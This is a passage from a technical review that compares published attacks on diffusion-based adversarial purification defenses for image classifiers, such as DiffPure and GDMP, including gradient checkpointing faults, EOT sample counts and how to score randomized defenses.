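The attacker then deletes that step's layers and moves back to the previous image, so memory never holds more than one step's layers. Du and colleagues found that this roughly doubles the computing time. It gives the full gradient as long as each rerun step matches the original run. When they checked their code against ordinary backpropagation, the gradients agreed to within about one part in a million.

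### From 74% to 47%

Lee and Kim were the first of these groups to show how much the choice of gradient mattered. They attacked DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images using PGD with EOT. Its accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients but 46.84% with surrogate gradients, where the standard deviation over five runs was only 1.4 points. The accuracy of GDMP, the guided version of diffusion purification, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with surrogate gradients. The strongest adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD.

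Attacking with better gradients also reversed some conclusions about how to build a purifier. The table shows GDMP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of guidance, one based on squared error and one on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity.

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

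SSIM gives the best clean accuracy but removes most of the defense's robustness. Someone who tested only with BPDA would choose it, because robustness would appear almost unchanged.

Lee and Kim also put a diffusion purifier in front of adversarially trained networks, a combination that had seemed to help when evaluated with the adjoint method. One such network kept 69.03% accuracy on its own, 58.24% with a purifier at a t* of 0.1, and 52.97% at a t* of 0.2.

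The surrogate doesn't have to match the purifier closely. In one experiment, the attacker computed gradients using a different denoising procedure from the defender's, which raised accuracy under attack by only two or three points at a t* of 0.1. A rough model of what the purifier removes seems far more useful than the identity function.

### Adding a loss along the way

Kang and colleagues thought the classifier's loss was too far from the input to give a usable gradient, so their attack, DiffAttack, adds a second loss at intermediate points. It compares the image xₜ at step t of the noising process with the image x′ₜ that the denoiser produces at the same noise level, and pushes them apart:

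maximize L_classifier + λ · Eₜ[ α(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ) ]

Here d measures the distance between the two images, α(t) weights the steps, and λ sets the balance between the losses. If denoising drifts from the original path, it should reconstruct the wrong image. The gradient of the added loss also passes through fewer steps to reach the input, because the loss is applied before denoising has finished. Spreading the loss evenly over the steps worked better than concentrating it near the beginning or end.

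Kang and colleagues supported the loss with a theorem. It bounds the total variation distance between the distributions of xₜ and x′ₜ, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), by a sum that includes the denoiser's error. The idea is that pushing the distributions apart must make the denoiser less accurate. However, the bound also contains the term

√(2 − 2·exp(−‖δ‖² / (8(1 − ᾱₜ))))

where δ is the perturbation. At a t* of 0.1, with every pixel value changed by 8/255, this term alone is about 1.4. The distance can never exceed 1, so the theorem tells an attacker nothing at the usual budget.

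Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack, with 100 attack steps and 20 EOT samples per step, reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.88%. With WideResNet-70-16, a larger classifier, accuracy fell from 71.29% to 45.31%. On ImageNet, accuracy with a ResNet-50 fell from 40.93% to 28.13%. They also attacked a purifier built on the discrete diffusion model of Ho and colleagues, to which the adjoint method doesn't apply. Its accuracy was 75.00% under BPDA and 54.69% under DiffAttack.

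The paper also describes a form of gradient checkpointing, which its authors believed nobody had used against diffusion purifiers before. With it, memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 diffusion steps, while ordinary backpropagation could not reach 30 steps on batches of 16 images.

### More steps and more samples

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), by Huanran Chen and colleagues, used gradient checkpointing and measured 53.52% for DiffPure, according to Li and colleagues, whose paper Chen also co-wrote. Li and colleagues judged that, despite the checkpointing, this attack had used too few steps or too few EOT samples. They also pointed out that Lee and Kim's surrogate did not provide the full gradient.

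Li and colleagues attacked DiffPure using gradient checkpointing, 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples per step, which reduced its accuracy to 45.83%. Accuracy was 45.64% with twice as many samples and 46.16% with twice as many steps. Both differences are well within the variation between runs, so this kind of attack seems to have reached its limit.

They compared their result with the 51.13% accuracy that Lee and Kim found with WideResNet-70-16. Lee and Kim used the same number of steps and samples, so if the two tests were otherwise alike, exact gradients lowered accuracy by about five points more than the surrogate did.

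Another of their experiments is a good check on the gradients. They replaced DiffPure's denoising procedure with DDIM, which adds no fresh noise and can take very large steps. Accuracy under attack was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with just one. Backpropagating through one step is easy, so if the long chain had still been spoiling the attacker's gradients, the 100-step version should have looked more robust.

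### Faults in the checkpointing code

Gradient checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the code reruns each step faithfully. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier implementations, found several faults and wrote a corrected version. They measured how most of these faults changed the gradient for a single CIFAR-10 image.

One fault is a rounding mismatch in the time that the denoiser takes as an input. torchsde, a widely used library, converts the starting time to a different number format. Checkpointing code that doesn't account for this conversion rounds differently, so it reruns each step at a slightly different time. The resulting gradient error grew with the length of the purification. At a t* of 0.1, it was as large as the correct gradient, the same error an attacker would make by setting the whole gradient to zero.

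This fault can't have ruined every earlier attack, though. Li and colleagues' checkpointed attack reduced accuracy to 45.83%, which would be very unlikely if its gradients were useless. Kassis and colleagues thought several earlier attacks had probably relied on torchsde, but the size of the error on one image doesn't show how much the fault weakened any particular attack.

Another fault is failing to reuse the forward pass's noise in the backward pass. This hardly matters for DiffPure, because each step starts from a saved image and adds its noise at the end, so the noise doesn't affect the step's gradient. But in some guided purifiers the guidance depends on the noise, so drawing new noise in the backward pass gives the wrong gradient.

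Guidance causes a further problem for attacks on GDMP. The attacked image enters the process at the start and again at every denoising step, where it serves as the guide. Basic checkpointing follows only the path from the start and misses the paths through the guide. GDMP's guidance is also a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out unless the user requests them. With GDMP's usual noise level, the error from these omissions was more than 10,000 times as large as the correct gradient.

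Kassis and colleagues also found that most attacks had averaged too few EOT samples. They computed the gradient 20 times for each sample size and measured how much the results varied. The variation shrank quickly up to about 64 samples and then leveled off. Earlier attacks had typically used only 10 or 20, largely because standard attack code purified the copies of an image one after another. Their version purified up to 128 copies in parallel and was up to 41 times faster.

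They ran AutoAttack on 256 images, with 128 samples per step but only ten attack steps. Robust accuracy, scored on a single purification of each final image, was 48.05% for DiffPure and 19.53% for GDMP. Lee and Kim's result for GDMP was about five points higher, a difference they attribute mostly to the guidance gradients. For DiffPure, the corrected gradients did no better than Lee and Kim's surrogate under this scoring, possibly because the attack had so few steps. Against a majority vote over ten purifications, the corrected gradients lowered accuracy to 39.45%, compared with 43.75% for the surrogate.

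### Exact gradients on more tests

Du and colleagues ran checkpointed attacks with 100 steps and 20 EOT samples on 510 CIFAR-10 images. They saved the attacked images, then measured DiffPure's accuracy on them with one purification and with the classifier's outputs averaged over 50 purifications. Under ordinary PGD, accuracy was 43.53% with one purification and 41.76% with averaging. Under the self-tuning PGD from AutoAttack, it was 45.69% and 42.75%.

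For comparison, they reran the older attacks and scored them the same way. The surrogate attack reduced accuracy to 50.39% with one purification, but its shorter denoising also lowered the purifier's clean accuracy in that test. The adjoint attack barely worked, leaving accuracy at 88.33% on a smaller sample. Nie's group and Lee and Kim had measured much lower accuracies with it, 70.64% and 74.38%, so results with the adjoint method evidently depend heavily on the implementation or the scoring.

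The discrete version of the purifier was weaker than DiffPure, with 41.56% accuracy on one purification and 35.48% on the average. Under BPDA, its accuracy had been 70.98% and 76.47%, respectively.

On ImageNet, 50 steps of PGD at 4/255 reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 24% with a ResNet-50 and 33% with a WideResNet-50-2. Nie and colleagues reported 40.93% and 44.39%. The new figures come from only 100 images, so each could be off by about nine points, but the drop for the ResNet-50 is larger than that. The ResNet-50 result is also well below the 37.89% that Nie's group measured for adversarial training.

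DiffPure lost much less accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 70.00% on one purification and 77.65% on the average, compared with the 78.58% first reported. Lee and Kim had measured 79.45% with a surrogate. The evidence that DiffPure's original evaluation was badly wrong therefore comes mainly from ℓ∞ attacks.

### Does DiffAttack's extra loss help?

Kang and colleagues' comparison of DiffAttack with the adjoint attack could not isolate the effect of the extra loss, because the two attacks also differed in other ways. For example, DiffAttack continued to attack images that the defense had already misclassified.

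Kassis and colleagues ran the attack with and without the extra loss, using the same corrected gradients. Under a majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the same against both versions. The extra loss strengthened the attack on GDMP by two points, which is too little to mean much on 256 images, and weakened the attack on DiffPure with an ImageNet classifier by about nine points.

The other reassessments support the same conclusion. Attacks that use only the classifier's loss reach 42% to 48% once they have good gradients, so vanishing gradients were probably not the main obstacle. The extra loss may have been more useful with poor gradients, which DiffAttack may have had. The DiffAttack paper describes a checkpointing method, but Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues both report that DiffAttack still used the adjoint method against DiffPure.

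The 46.88% may also be too low. Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack on their own 510 images, saved the attacked images and purified them again. Accuracy was 55.49% on one purification and 61.57% on the average of 50. They suggest that counting an attack as successful as soon as one purification fails overstates its strength. Suppose the defense misclassifies an image on only 3% of its runs. An attack that checks the image once at each of 100 steps has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, even though the defense would classify the image correctly on 97% of new runs.

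The direction of the change supports this explanation. With averaging, an image counts as a success for the attacker only if the defense fails on most runs. Averaging raised accuracy by six points on DiffAttack's images but lowered it by three on the images from Du's version of AutoAttack's PGD. Many of DiffAttack's successes were therefore probably on images that the defense usually classified correctly.

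### Why AutoAttack did worse than PGD

AutoAttack is generally stronger than plain PGD, but Lee and Kim found the opposite for diffusion purifiers. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim noted that AutoAttack may not suit randomized defenses and recommended PGD with EOT instead.

The difference may arise because AutoAttack keeps the first image that the classifier gets wrong, which had also weakened it against random transformations. Du and colleagues' version instead kept the image with the highest loss. In an example they plotted, the loss at the first mistake was much lower than it became later in the attack. AutoAttack's self-tuning step size is unlikely to explain the difference, because they got nearly the same accuracy with a fixed step size.

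This could also explain why AutoAttack gave similar results against DiffPure with checkpointed gradients and with a surrogate. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured 62.11% with checkpointed gradients, in the same work that questioned DiffPure's theory, while Lee and Kim got 63.60% with a surrogate. The choice of attack may therefore have mattered more than the choice of gradient.

Kassis and colleagues blame faulty gradients instead, and they have some evidence. When they repeated a stricter test by Liu's group, which counts an image as correct only if all 20 final purifications succeed, accuracy fell from 56.25% to 30.86%. They used only ten EOT samples per step, so extra samples can't explain the drop. Both explanations may be partly right, but nobody has changed the gradient code and the stopping rule one at a time to find out.

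### How far the results agree

The table collects the CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure at 8/255 and a t* of 0.1.

| Source | Attack and gradient | Steps | EOT samples | Purifications scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate | 200 | 20 | 1 | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack | 100 | 20 | 1 | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, rescored by Du and colleagues | DiffAttack | 100 | 20 | 1 | 55.49% |
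| DiffAttack, rescored by Du and colleagues | DiffAttack | 100 | 20 | 50, averaged | 61.57% |
| Huanran Chen and colleagues | Checkpointed | – | – | – | 53.52% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, checkpointed | 200 | 20 | 1 | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, checkpointed | 10 | 128 | 1 | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | AutoAttack, checkpointed | 100 | 10 | 1 at each step | 35.16% |
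| Du and colleagues | AutoAttack's PGD, checkpointed | 100 | 20 | 1 | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | AutoAttack's PGD, checkpointed | 100 | 20 | 50, averaged | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD, checkpointed | 100 | 20 | 1 | 43.53% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD, checkpointed | 100 | 20 | 50, averaged | 41.76% |

Excluding DiffAttack, four groups measured robust accuracy of 42% to 48% with separately written attacks. The margin of error is about four points for the tests on 510 or 512 images and six for the one on 256, so these results are consistent with a single underlying value. Their agreement makes it unlikely that a bug in one group's code caused the drop in DiffPure's robust accuracy. It also suggests that better gradients alone won't lower the figure much further, especially since Li and colleagues gained nothing from more steps or samples.

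The agreement is weaker evidence that DiffPure's true robust accuracy is near 45%, because all of these attacks take gradient steps from the clean image using similar losses and could miss the same adversarial examples. DiffAttack's 46.88% also shows that an attack can produce a similar figure for the wrong reason.

The 35.16% for the larger classifier is well below the range, even though larger classifiers had usually done slightly better with DiffPure. This attack checked one purification at every step and stopped at the first mistake, so the defense had to classify the image correctly up to 100 times in a row. This stricter scoring probably explains most of the gap.

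## Scoring a defense whose answer changes from run to run

Diffusion purifiers draw new noise on each run, so purifying one attacked image ten times can lead to more than one label. Whether the attack succeeded then depends on how the evaluator counts the labels. One attack left DiffPure with a robust accuracy of 17% under one counting rule and 39% under another.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a defended classifier gets an attacked image wrong on 10% of its runs. An evaluator who runs it once will record a successful attack 10% of the time. One who runs it ten times and counts the attack as successful if any run is wrong will record a success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the evaluator instead requires at least six of the ten runs to be wrong, the probability is about 0.015%, or one in 7,000.

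| Error rate per run | One run is wrong | At least one of ten is wrong | Six or more of ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 0.015% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 70% | 70% | almost 100% | 85% |

Scoring a single purification per image suits a system that classifies each image once and gives the attacker one try. Over a few hundred finished images, it gives a fair estimate of how often the defense is right on average, so Kassis and colleagues seem to go too far in calling it statistically invalid. But it can't show whether the errors come from a few images that always fail or from many that fail occasionally, which matters if the attacker can try again.

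Worst-of-N accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels all N purified versions of it correctly. This fits an attacker who can resubmit the same image and needs only one success. If a face-recognition login locks after ten failed attempts, N is ten. A spam or phishing filter usually has no such limit, as Kassis and colleagues point out, so even a small error rate is dangerous. If the filter misclassifies an image in 1% of runs, a spammer who submits it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting it through.

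Majority-vote accuracy scores a defense that purifies each image several times and returns the most common label. An attacker then gains very little by resubmitting an image that the defense usually classifies correctly. Voting takes more computation, but the purifications can run in parallel. On an A100 graphics card, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to purify a CIFAR-10 image once, 6.5 seconds for ten copies and 26.5 seconds for 128.

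The averaged classifier also uses many purifications, but it averages the class scores instead of counting labels, so its result can differ from the vote's. If "truck" scores slightly higher than "frog" on six purifications and "frog" scores much higher on the other four, the vote returns "truck" and the average may return "frog".

### DiffHammer and the attacker who tries again

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind GDMP, argued for worst-of-N scoring in *DiffHammer*. If a defense misclassifies an image with probability p on each run, its chance of surviving M submissions is (1 − p)ᴹ. For an error rate of 10% and ten submissions, this is 35%. An evaluator who purifies the image only once must estimate p as either 0 or 1, and so puts the chance of survival at 100% nine times out of ten. Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate of the chance of survival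 requires at least M purifications, because the expected value of any score based on N runs is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, while (1 − p)ᴹ has degree M.

Variation between runs matters because an attack on the same image can succeed on some runs and fail on others. Under one attack on DiffPure, 46.3% of the images had a success rate strictly between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues argue that expectation over transformation (EOT) is a poor way to attack a randomized purifier. EOT averages gradients over the purifier's random draws, which works well if one perturbation can fool most of those draws. Wang and colleagues assume instead that the draws fall into two groups: the largest set that a single perturbation can fool, and the rest, whose gradients point in other directions. They call the resulting conflict the gradient dilemma.

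Suppose the attacker chooses a single number r. A value of 6 works best against 60% of the defense's random draws and −6 works best against the other 40%, and in each group the loss falls with the squared distance from the best value. The average loss is highest at r = 1.2. If r must be within 2 of a group's best value to fool the classifier on those draws, 1.2 never succeeds, while an attacker who ignored the smaller group would choose 6 and succeed on 60% of runs. Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this result for groups whose best perturbations are far enough apart.

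DiffHammer tries to find the larger group as it goes. Each step has four parts:

1. Purify the current image ten times and classify the results, which also scores the previous step.
2. Look for one change to the purified images that would fool as many of them as possible, and use it to estimate how likely each draw is to belong to the vulnerable group.
3. Weight each draw's gradient by that probability and add the gradients up.
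4. Pass the total back through the purifier and update the image.

Backpropagating through the purifier would normally require ten slow backward passes, one for each purification. DiffHammer instead adds up the gradients at the purifier's output, where they take little computation, and sends the sum back through one representative purification. Wang and colleagues call this shortcut gradient grafting. It weakened the attack by about 3.5 percentage points of average accuracy on DiffPure.

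The evaluation used 512 CIFAR-10 images, perturbations of up to 8/255 and a WideResNet-70-16 classifier. "Average" in the table is the share of all runs that gave the right label, so it estimates the same accuracy as scoring one purification per image, but with less noise.

| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, worst of ten | GDMP, average | GDMP, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% | 93.26% | 83.79% |
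| BPDA with EOT | 70.74% | 36.72% | 80.57% | 51.95% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

The first row is an essential control because it shows that, even without an attack, DiffPure loses 14 points just from having to classify each image correctly ten times in a row. If every image had the same 9% error rate, worst-of-ten accuracy would be only 39%, so the errors must be concentrated on a minority of difficult images. Worst-of-ten scoring also makes weak attacks look strong. DiffPure's average accuracy is 18 points higher under BPDA than under PGD, but its worst-of-ten accuracy is less than six points higher, because a small rise in the error rate is enough to produce one mistake in ten runs.

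The Imagenette results are harder to attribute to chance. DiffPure's worst-of-ten accuracy fell from 95.31% on clean images to 31.25% under DiffHammer at 4/255.

Randomness can also weaken a classifier that is already robust. One adversarially trained network kept 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack without purification. With DiffPure added, its accuracy under the strongest attacks fell to 51.75% on average and 35.15% on the worst of ten runs. The network alone always gives the same answer, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image.

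### Does the gradient dilemma exist?

Kassis and colleagues doubt that DiffHammer is stronger than an ordinary averaged attack. They found a mismatch in the step sizes in Wang's code and reran both attacks with the same corrected gradients. Under a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffHammer left DiffPure with 38.28% accuracy and the ordinary attack left it with 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256. Against GDMP, DiffHammer was clearly worse, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.80% for the ordinary attack.

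DiffHammer did better against DiffPure on the worst-of-ten score, with 10.16% compared with 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to random variation, but a gap of 18 images is rather large for that. Another possible explanation is that DiffHammer concentrates on the draws that are easiest to fool, which helps when one mistake is enough but may not when the attacker needs a majority. However, it had no advantage on GDMP's worst-of-ten score, so the evidence is mixed. Much of DiffHammer's original lead over PGD probably came from the faulty gradients.

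### Worst of ten and majority vote in DiffBreak

The ordinary attack ran for up to 100 steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, again with WideResNet-70-16. The table compares its results with clean accuracy under the same rule. Kassis and colleagues purified each image only once when measuring clean accuracy in their worst-case tests, so the worst-of-ten clean accuracy comes from Wang and colleagues, who used the same kind of classifier on a different sample of images.

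| Scoring rule | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | GDMP, clean | GDMP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purification | 89.06% | 35.16% | 91.80% | 8.59% |
| Worst of ten | 76.56% | 17.19% | 83.79% | 7.03% |
| Majority of ten | 91.02% | 39.45% | 92.19% | 16.80% |
| Majority of 128 | 92.19% | 47.72% | 92.19% | 32.81% |

Under every scoring rule, the attack lowers accuracy far more than the defense's randomness does. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight purifications per image, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 12% to 21% when scored on the worst of the eight and 30% to 33% by majority vote, depending on the classifier. Its clean accuracy by majority vote was about 77%.

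However, an attacker with ten submissions probably could not get the figure as low as 17.19%. The attack purified the image ten times at every step and stopped at the first misclassification, so an image had to be classified correctly 1,000 times to survive all 100 steps. As with DiffAttack, some of the successes were therefore probably lucky draws on images that would usually fail to fool the defense in a real submission.

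Kassis and colleagues repeated a test from Liu's group that scores only the finished images, across 20 purifications. With this classifier and 20 attack steps, DiffPure kept 35.16% accuracy and GDMP kept 8.59%. The shorter attack may explain part of the gap between DiffPure's 35.16% here and its other score of 17.19%, and repeated checking probably explains some of it too.

Small majority votes have a milder form of the same problem. If the defense gets an image wrong on 40% of runs, a vote of ten is wrong about 17% of the time, so an attack that checks the result at every step will soon hit a wrong vote. A vote of 128 is wrong less than 1% of the time. This may be one reason accuracy rose with the larger vote, even though the attacker also averaged 128 gradients per step instead of ten. For a defender who can run the larger vote, the 47.72% is the better estimate of accuracy under attack.

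### The case against counting one bad draw

Hill and colleagues had raised this objection in 2020, when they tested their long-run energy model. If a defense has a small but real chance of error on an image, they argued, randomness alone can make the image look adversarial. They proposed evaluating

F(x) = E[ f(g(x)) ]

where the expectation averages the classifier's scores over the random draws of the purifier g. F itself isn't random, so each image has one definite label under it. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, but more draws bring the estimate closer. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied when they averaged about ten draws but was consistently right with about 150.

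Their attack purified the image 15 times at each step. When the average over those 15 runs gave the wrong label, they purified the image another 150 times and counted a success only if the new average was also wrong. They suspected that some of the successes found after hundreds of attack steps were still due to luck.

Du and colleagues separated scoring from the attack by saving the finished adversarial images and averaging over 50 purifications afterward. Scoring the energy model this way took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes to rerun the full evaluation.

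To measure the effect of chance, DiffPure was scored three times on the same 60 images under attack. With one purification per image, accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 purifications per image, it was 55%, 57% and 58%. The scores varied less with 50 purifications, as expected, but three trials are too few to measure the spread precisely.

Averaging doesn't always help the defense. For the discrete diffusion purifier, averaging over 50 purifications instead of using one raised clean accuracy from 85.69% to 92.94% but lowered accuracy under attack from 40.20% to 35.29%, presumably because it removed the occasional successes that came from chance.

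Although their numbers differ, the two sides agree that one purification per image is not enough. In slides presenting DiffBreak, Kassis and colleagues say that scoring one purification overstates robustness and scoring the worst of N understates it, and they offer the majority vote as a compromise. Wang and colleagues recommend worst-of-N scoring specifically for systems where attackers can resubmit.

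The remaining disagreement is mostly about which system to test. DiffPure as published classifies a single purification, so an attacker might succeed by resubmitting the same image, and a good score for an averaged version doesn't remove that risk. Hill and colleagues built averaging into their defense and accepted the extra runs it requires. An evaluator could cover both cases by saving the finished adversarial images and publishing how often each one is misclassified over many fresh purifications. Readers could then calculate the accuracy for one purification, for ten submissions or for a vote.

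### An attack that survives the vote

With majority voting, DiffPure remained somewhat robust to perturbations of 8/255, and Kassis and colleagues wanted to see whether a different kind of perturbation could remove that robustness. They reasoned that the purifier's noise easily masks ordinary attacks, which change neighboring pixels in unrelated ways, but that smooth changes spread over many pixels should survive better.

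Their low-frequency attack adapts UnMarker, a method by two of the same researchers for removing watermarks from images. It first adds a change δ to the image, then passes the result through a chain of filters. Each filter replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood, and the attack learns separate weights for every pixel. It can therefore blur heavily where people won't notice and leave visible edges mostly alone. It minimizes

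ℓ(x′) + c · max( LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0 )

where x′ is the filtered image and ℓ is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one, after purification. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing their features inside a trained network. The second term penalizes any distance above 0.05, and the attack discards images that end up over the limit.

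On CIFAR-10, with a vote over 128 runs, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with the other, and GDMP's was 0% and 0.39%. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight runs, neither purifier exceeded 0.39%, which is one image out of 256. Clean accuracy under the same votes was 92% to 93% on CIFAR-10 and 72% to 77% on ImageNet.

We can learn little from these results about robustness at 8/255. An LPIPS distance of 0.05 doesn't correspond to any value of ε, and a smooth change can move many pixels by more than 8/255 while still looking minor. The attacker therefore chose from a different set of images, so the drop from 47.72% to 3.13% doesn't show that the earlier attack missed adversarial examples within its budget.

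These results show that voting over many purifications gives no general protection against changes that are hard to see. This matters because Nie and colleagues had presented resistance to unfamiliar attacks as one of DiffPure's main advantages. Because each vote covers 128 purifications, lucky draws can't explain much of the result on CIFAR-10.

It is less certain how visible the changes are. Kassis and colleagues took the limit of 0.05 from earlier work on watermark removal and perceptual hashing (a way of recognizing near-copies of an image). They published examples of attacked images but did not ask people to judge them. The attack may also be too strong to reveal much about purification in particular. When they put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell to 0.78%. It would help to know how such a network does against this attack without a purifier.

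StAdv, the image-warping attack, could also defeat every purifier and classifier that Kassis and colleagues tested under majority vote. The warping was hard to notice on CIFAR-10's small images but badly distorted ImageNet images.

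## Whether diffusion purification removes perturbations or hides the gradient

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies essentially every image under PGD at 8/255. With DiffPure in front of it, the classifier keeps 42% to 48% accuracy under most of the attacks with good gradients. The purifier evidently has some effect, but researchers disagree about what it does.

Nie and colleagues propose that diffusion purification works because the added noise washes out the perturbation. Another explanation is that the purifier's randomness keeps the attacker from finding the best perturbation. Purification may also shrink the differences between nearby images, so that the perturbation reaches the classifier at a fraction of its original size. More than one of these explanations can be true. The distinction matters because a better attack might overcome randomness, but the purifier would still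 shrink the perturbation even if the attacker had exact gradients.

### Attacks that know the noise

A fixed-noise attack can isolate the effect of randomness by letting the attacker know the random draws that the defense will use. The purifier then always gives the same output for the same input, so the attacker can run PGD on it without averaging over random draws.

Liu and colleagues ran such attacks on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, using 20 PGD steps and perturbations of up to 8/255. They tested attackers who knew the noise used in the noising stage, in the denoising steps, in both or in neither. This table shows the results for DDPM, the sampler of Ho and colleagues.

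| Noise the attacker knows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noising stage only | 45.41% |
| Denoising steps only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

DDIM is random only in the noising stage. Its accuracy was 42.19% against an attacker who knew none of the noise, but fell to nearly zero when the attacker knew the noise from that stage.

The noise covers the perturbation equally well whether or not the attacker knows the noise, so DDIM should have kept its accuracy if covering the perturbation were enough. Liu and colleagues concluded that diffusion purifiers mainly rely on randomness to evade attacks and can be weak at removing perturbations. One could reply that Nie and colleagues' theory compares distributions of noisy images, so it only ever applied to noise that nobody knows in advance.

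The 16.80% comes from a smaller diffusion network run with DiffPure's settings, though people sometimes cite it as DiffPure's accuracy. DiffPure's own network did better when the noise was unknown, with 55.96% accuracy under the same attack.

Yuezhang and Wei got a similar result in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a DDPM purifier kept 71.9% accuracy under PGD with fresh noise and 23.7% with fixed noise. On 200 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, though they used BPDA for this test because full gradients took too much computation. They attribute most of the robustness reported earlier to gradient masking caused by randomness.

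The 48-point drop on CIFAR-10 overstates the effect of randomness, because the 71.9% came from an attack that did not average over the noise. With EOT, which does, accuracy was 59.3%. Liu and colleagues reduced a DDPM purifier's accuracy to 41.02% using 200 steps and 20 samples per step. Compared with that figure, knowing the noise lowers accuracy by about 17 to 24 points, although a longer fixed-noise attack might widen the gap.

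### A fixed seed that seemed to change little

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They reset the random seed so that DiffPure reused the same noise, then ran AutoAttack's version of PGD. Accuracy was 88% with the usual random noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when the defense alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it matched the random version. Most of the robustness remained without randomness, so they attributed it to the denoising.

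They found the same for an energy-based purifier that is random only in its initial noise, and for randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. With smoothing, the random and fixed versions were about equally robust once the vote covered five copies.

The DiffPure result is weak evidence of how much of a perturbation the denoiser removes, because the attack barely worked. It left accuracy at 88%, about what DiffPure scores on clean images. The attack used DiffPure's published code, which relies on the adjoint method, and Du and colleagues' adjoint attack later did no better.

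The fixed version may also have been partly random. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but DiffPure also adds noise at every denoising step. If their seed did not control that later noise, they had fixed only the initial noise. Liu and colleagues' DDPM purifier lost two points when the attacker knew its initial noise.

### Purified images are further from the originals

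Yuezhang and Wei found that purified images were much further from the clean originals than the attacked images were, whereas they should have been closer if purification recovered the clean image. With the DDPM purifier, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64 after purification. On the 0-to-255 scale, the typical change per pixel value rose from about 5 to about 17. Structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. With DDIM, the distance rose from 1.08 to 2.81.

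Random noise of the same size as the attack gave nearly the same result, so these findings are not specific to attacks. Purification increased the noisy images' distance from the originals from 1.00 to 3.60. It brought images substantially closer to the originals only when the changes were far larger, as with random noise of up to 128/255, where it reduced the distance from 16.05 to 9.31.

These measurements show that the purifier doesn't restore the original image, but they don't show that the perturbation survives. A purifier could move the image a long way by redrawing details, such as replacing every blade of grass with a different one, and still erase the perturbation. Most of the distance seems to come from such redrawing. When Yuezhang and Wei purified the same clean image repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, the results lay an average of 3.28 from their center.

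They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to test whether purification makes attacked images, as a group, more like clean ones. FID compares the statistics of image features in two collections, and a lower value means a closer match. Purification lowered the FID, but a lower FID did not reliably indicate greater robustness. For a purifier that skips the noising stage and only denoises, going from 20 steps to 150 raised the FID from 0.150 to 0.201, while accuracy under a fixed-noise attack rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

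### How much the purifier shrinks a perturbation

A more useful comparison is between the purified clean image and the purified attacked image, with the same noise in both runs. This leaves out the redrawing that the two have in common. Yuezhang and Wei surrounded each clean image with randomly perturbed copies at a distance of about 1.00. After purification with fixed noise, the copies lay only 0.24 from their center. They call the ratio of the two distances the compression rate:

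compression rate = ‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖

Here g is the purifier with its noise fixed and η is a small random change to the image x. At a rate of 0.231, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to roughly 2/255 before it reaches the classifier. The defended classifier should then be about as accurate at 8/255 as the undefended classifier is at 2/255, apart from mistakes that purification introduces.

Yuezhang and Wei tested this by measuring how large a perturbation the classifier could withstand on each purified clean image. The table compares their predictions with accuracy under the fixed-noise attack, for purifiers with 100 denoising steps.

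| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

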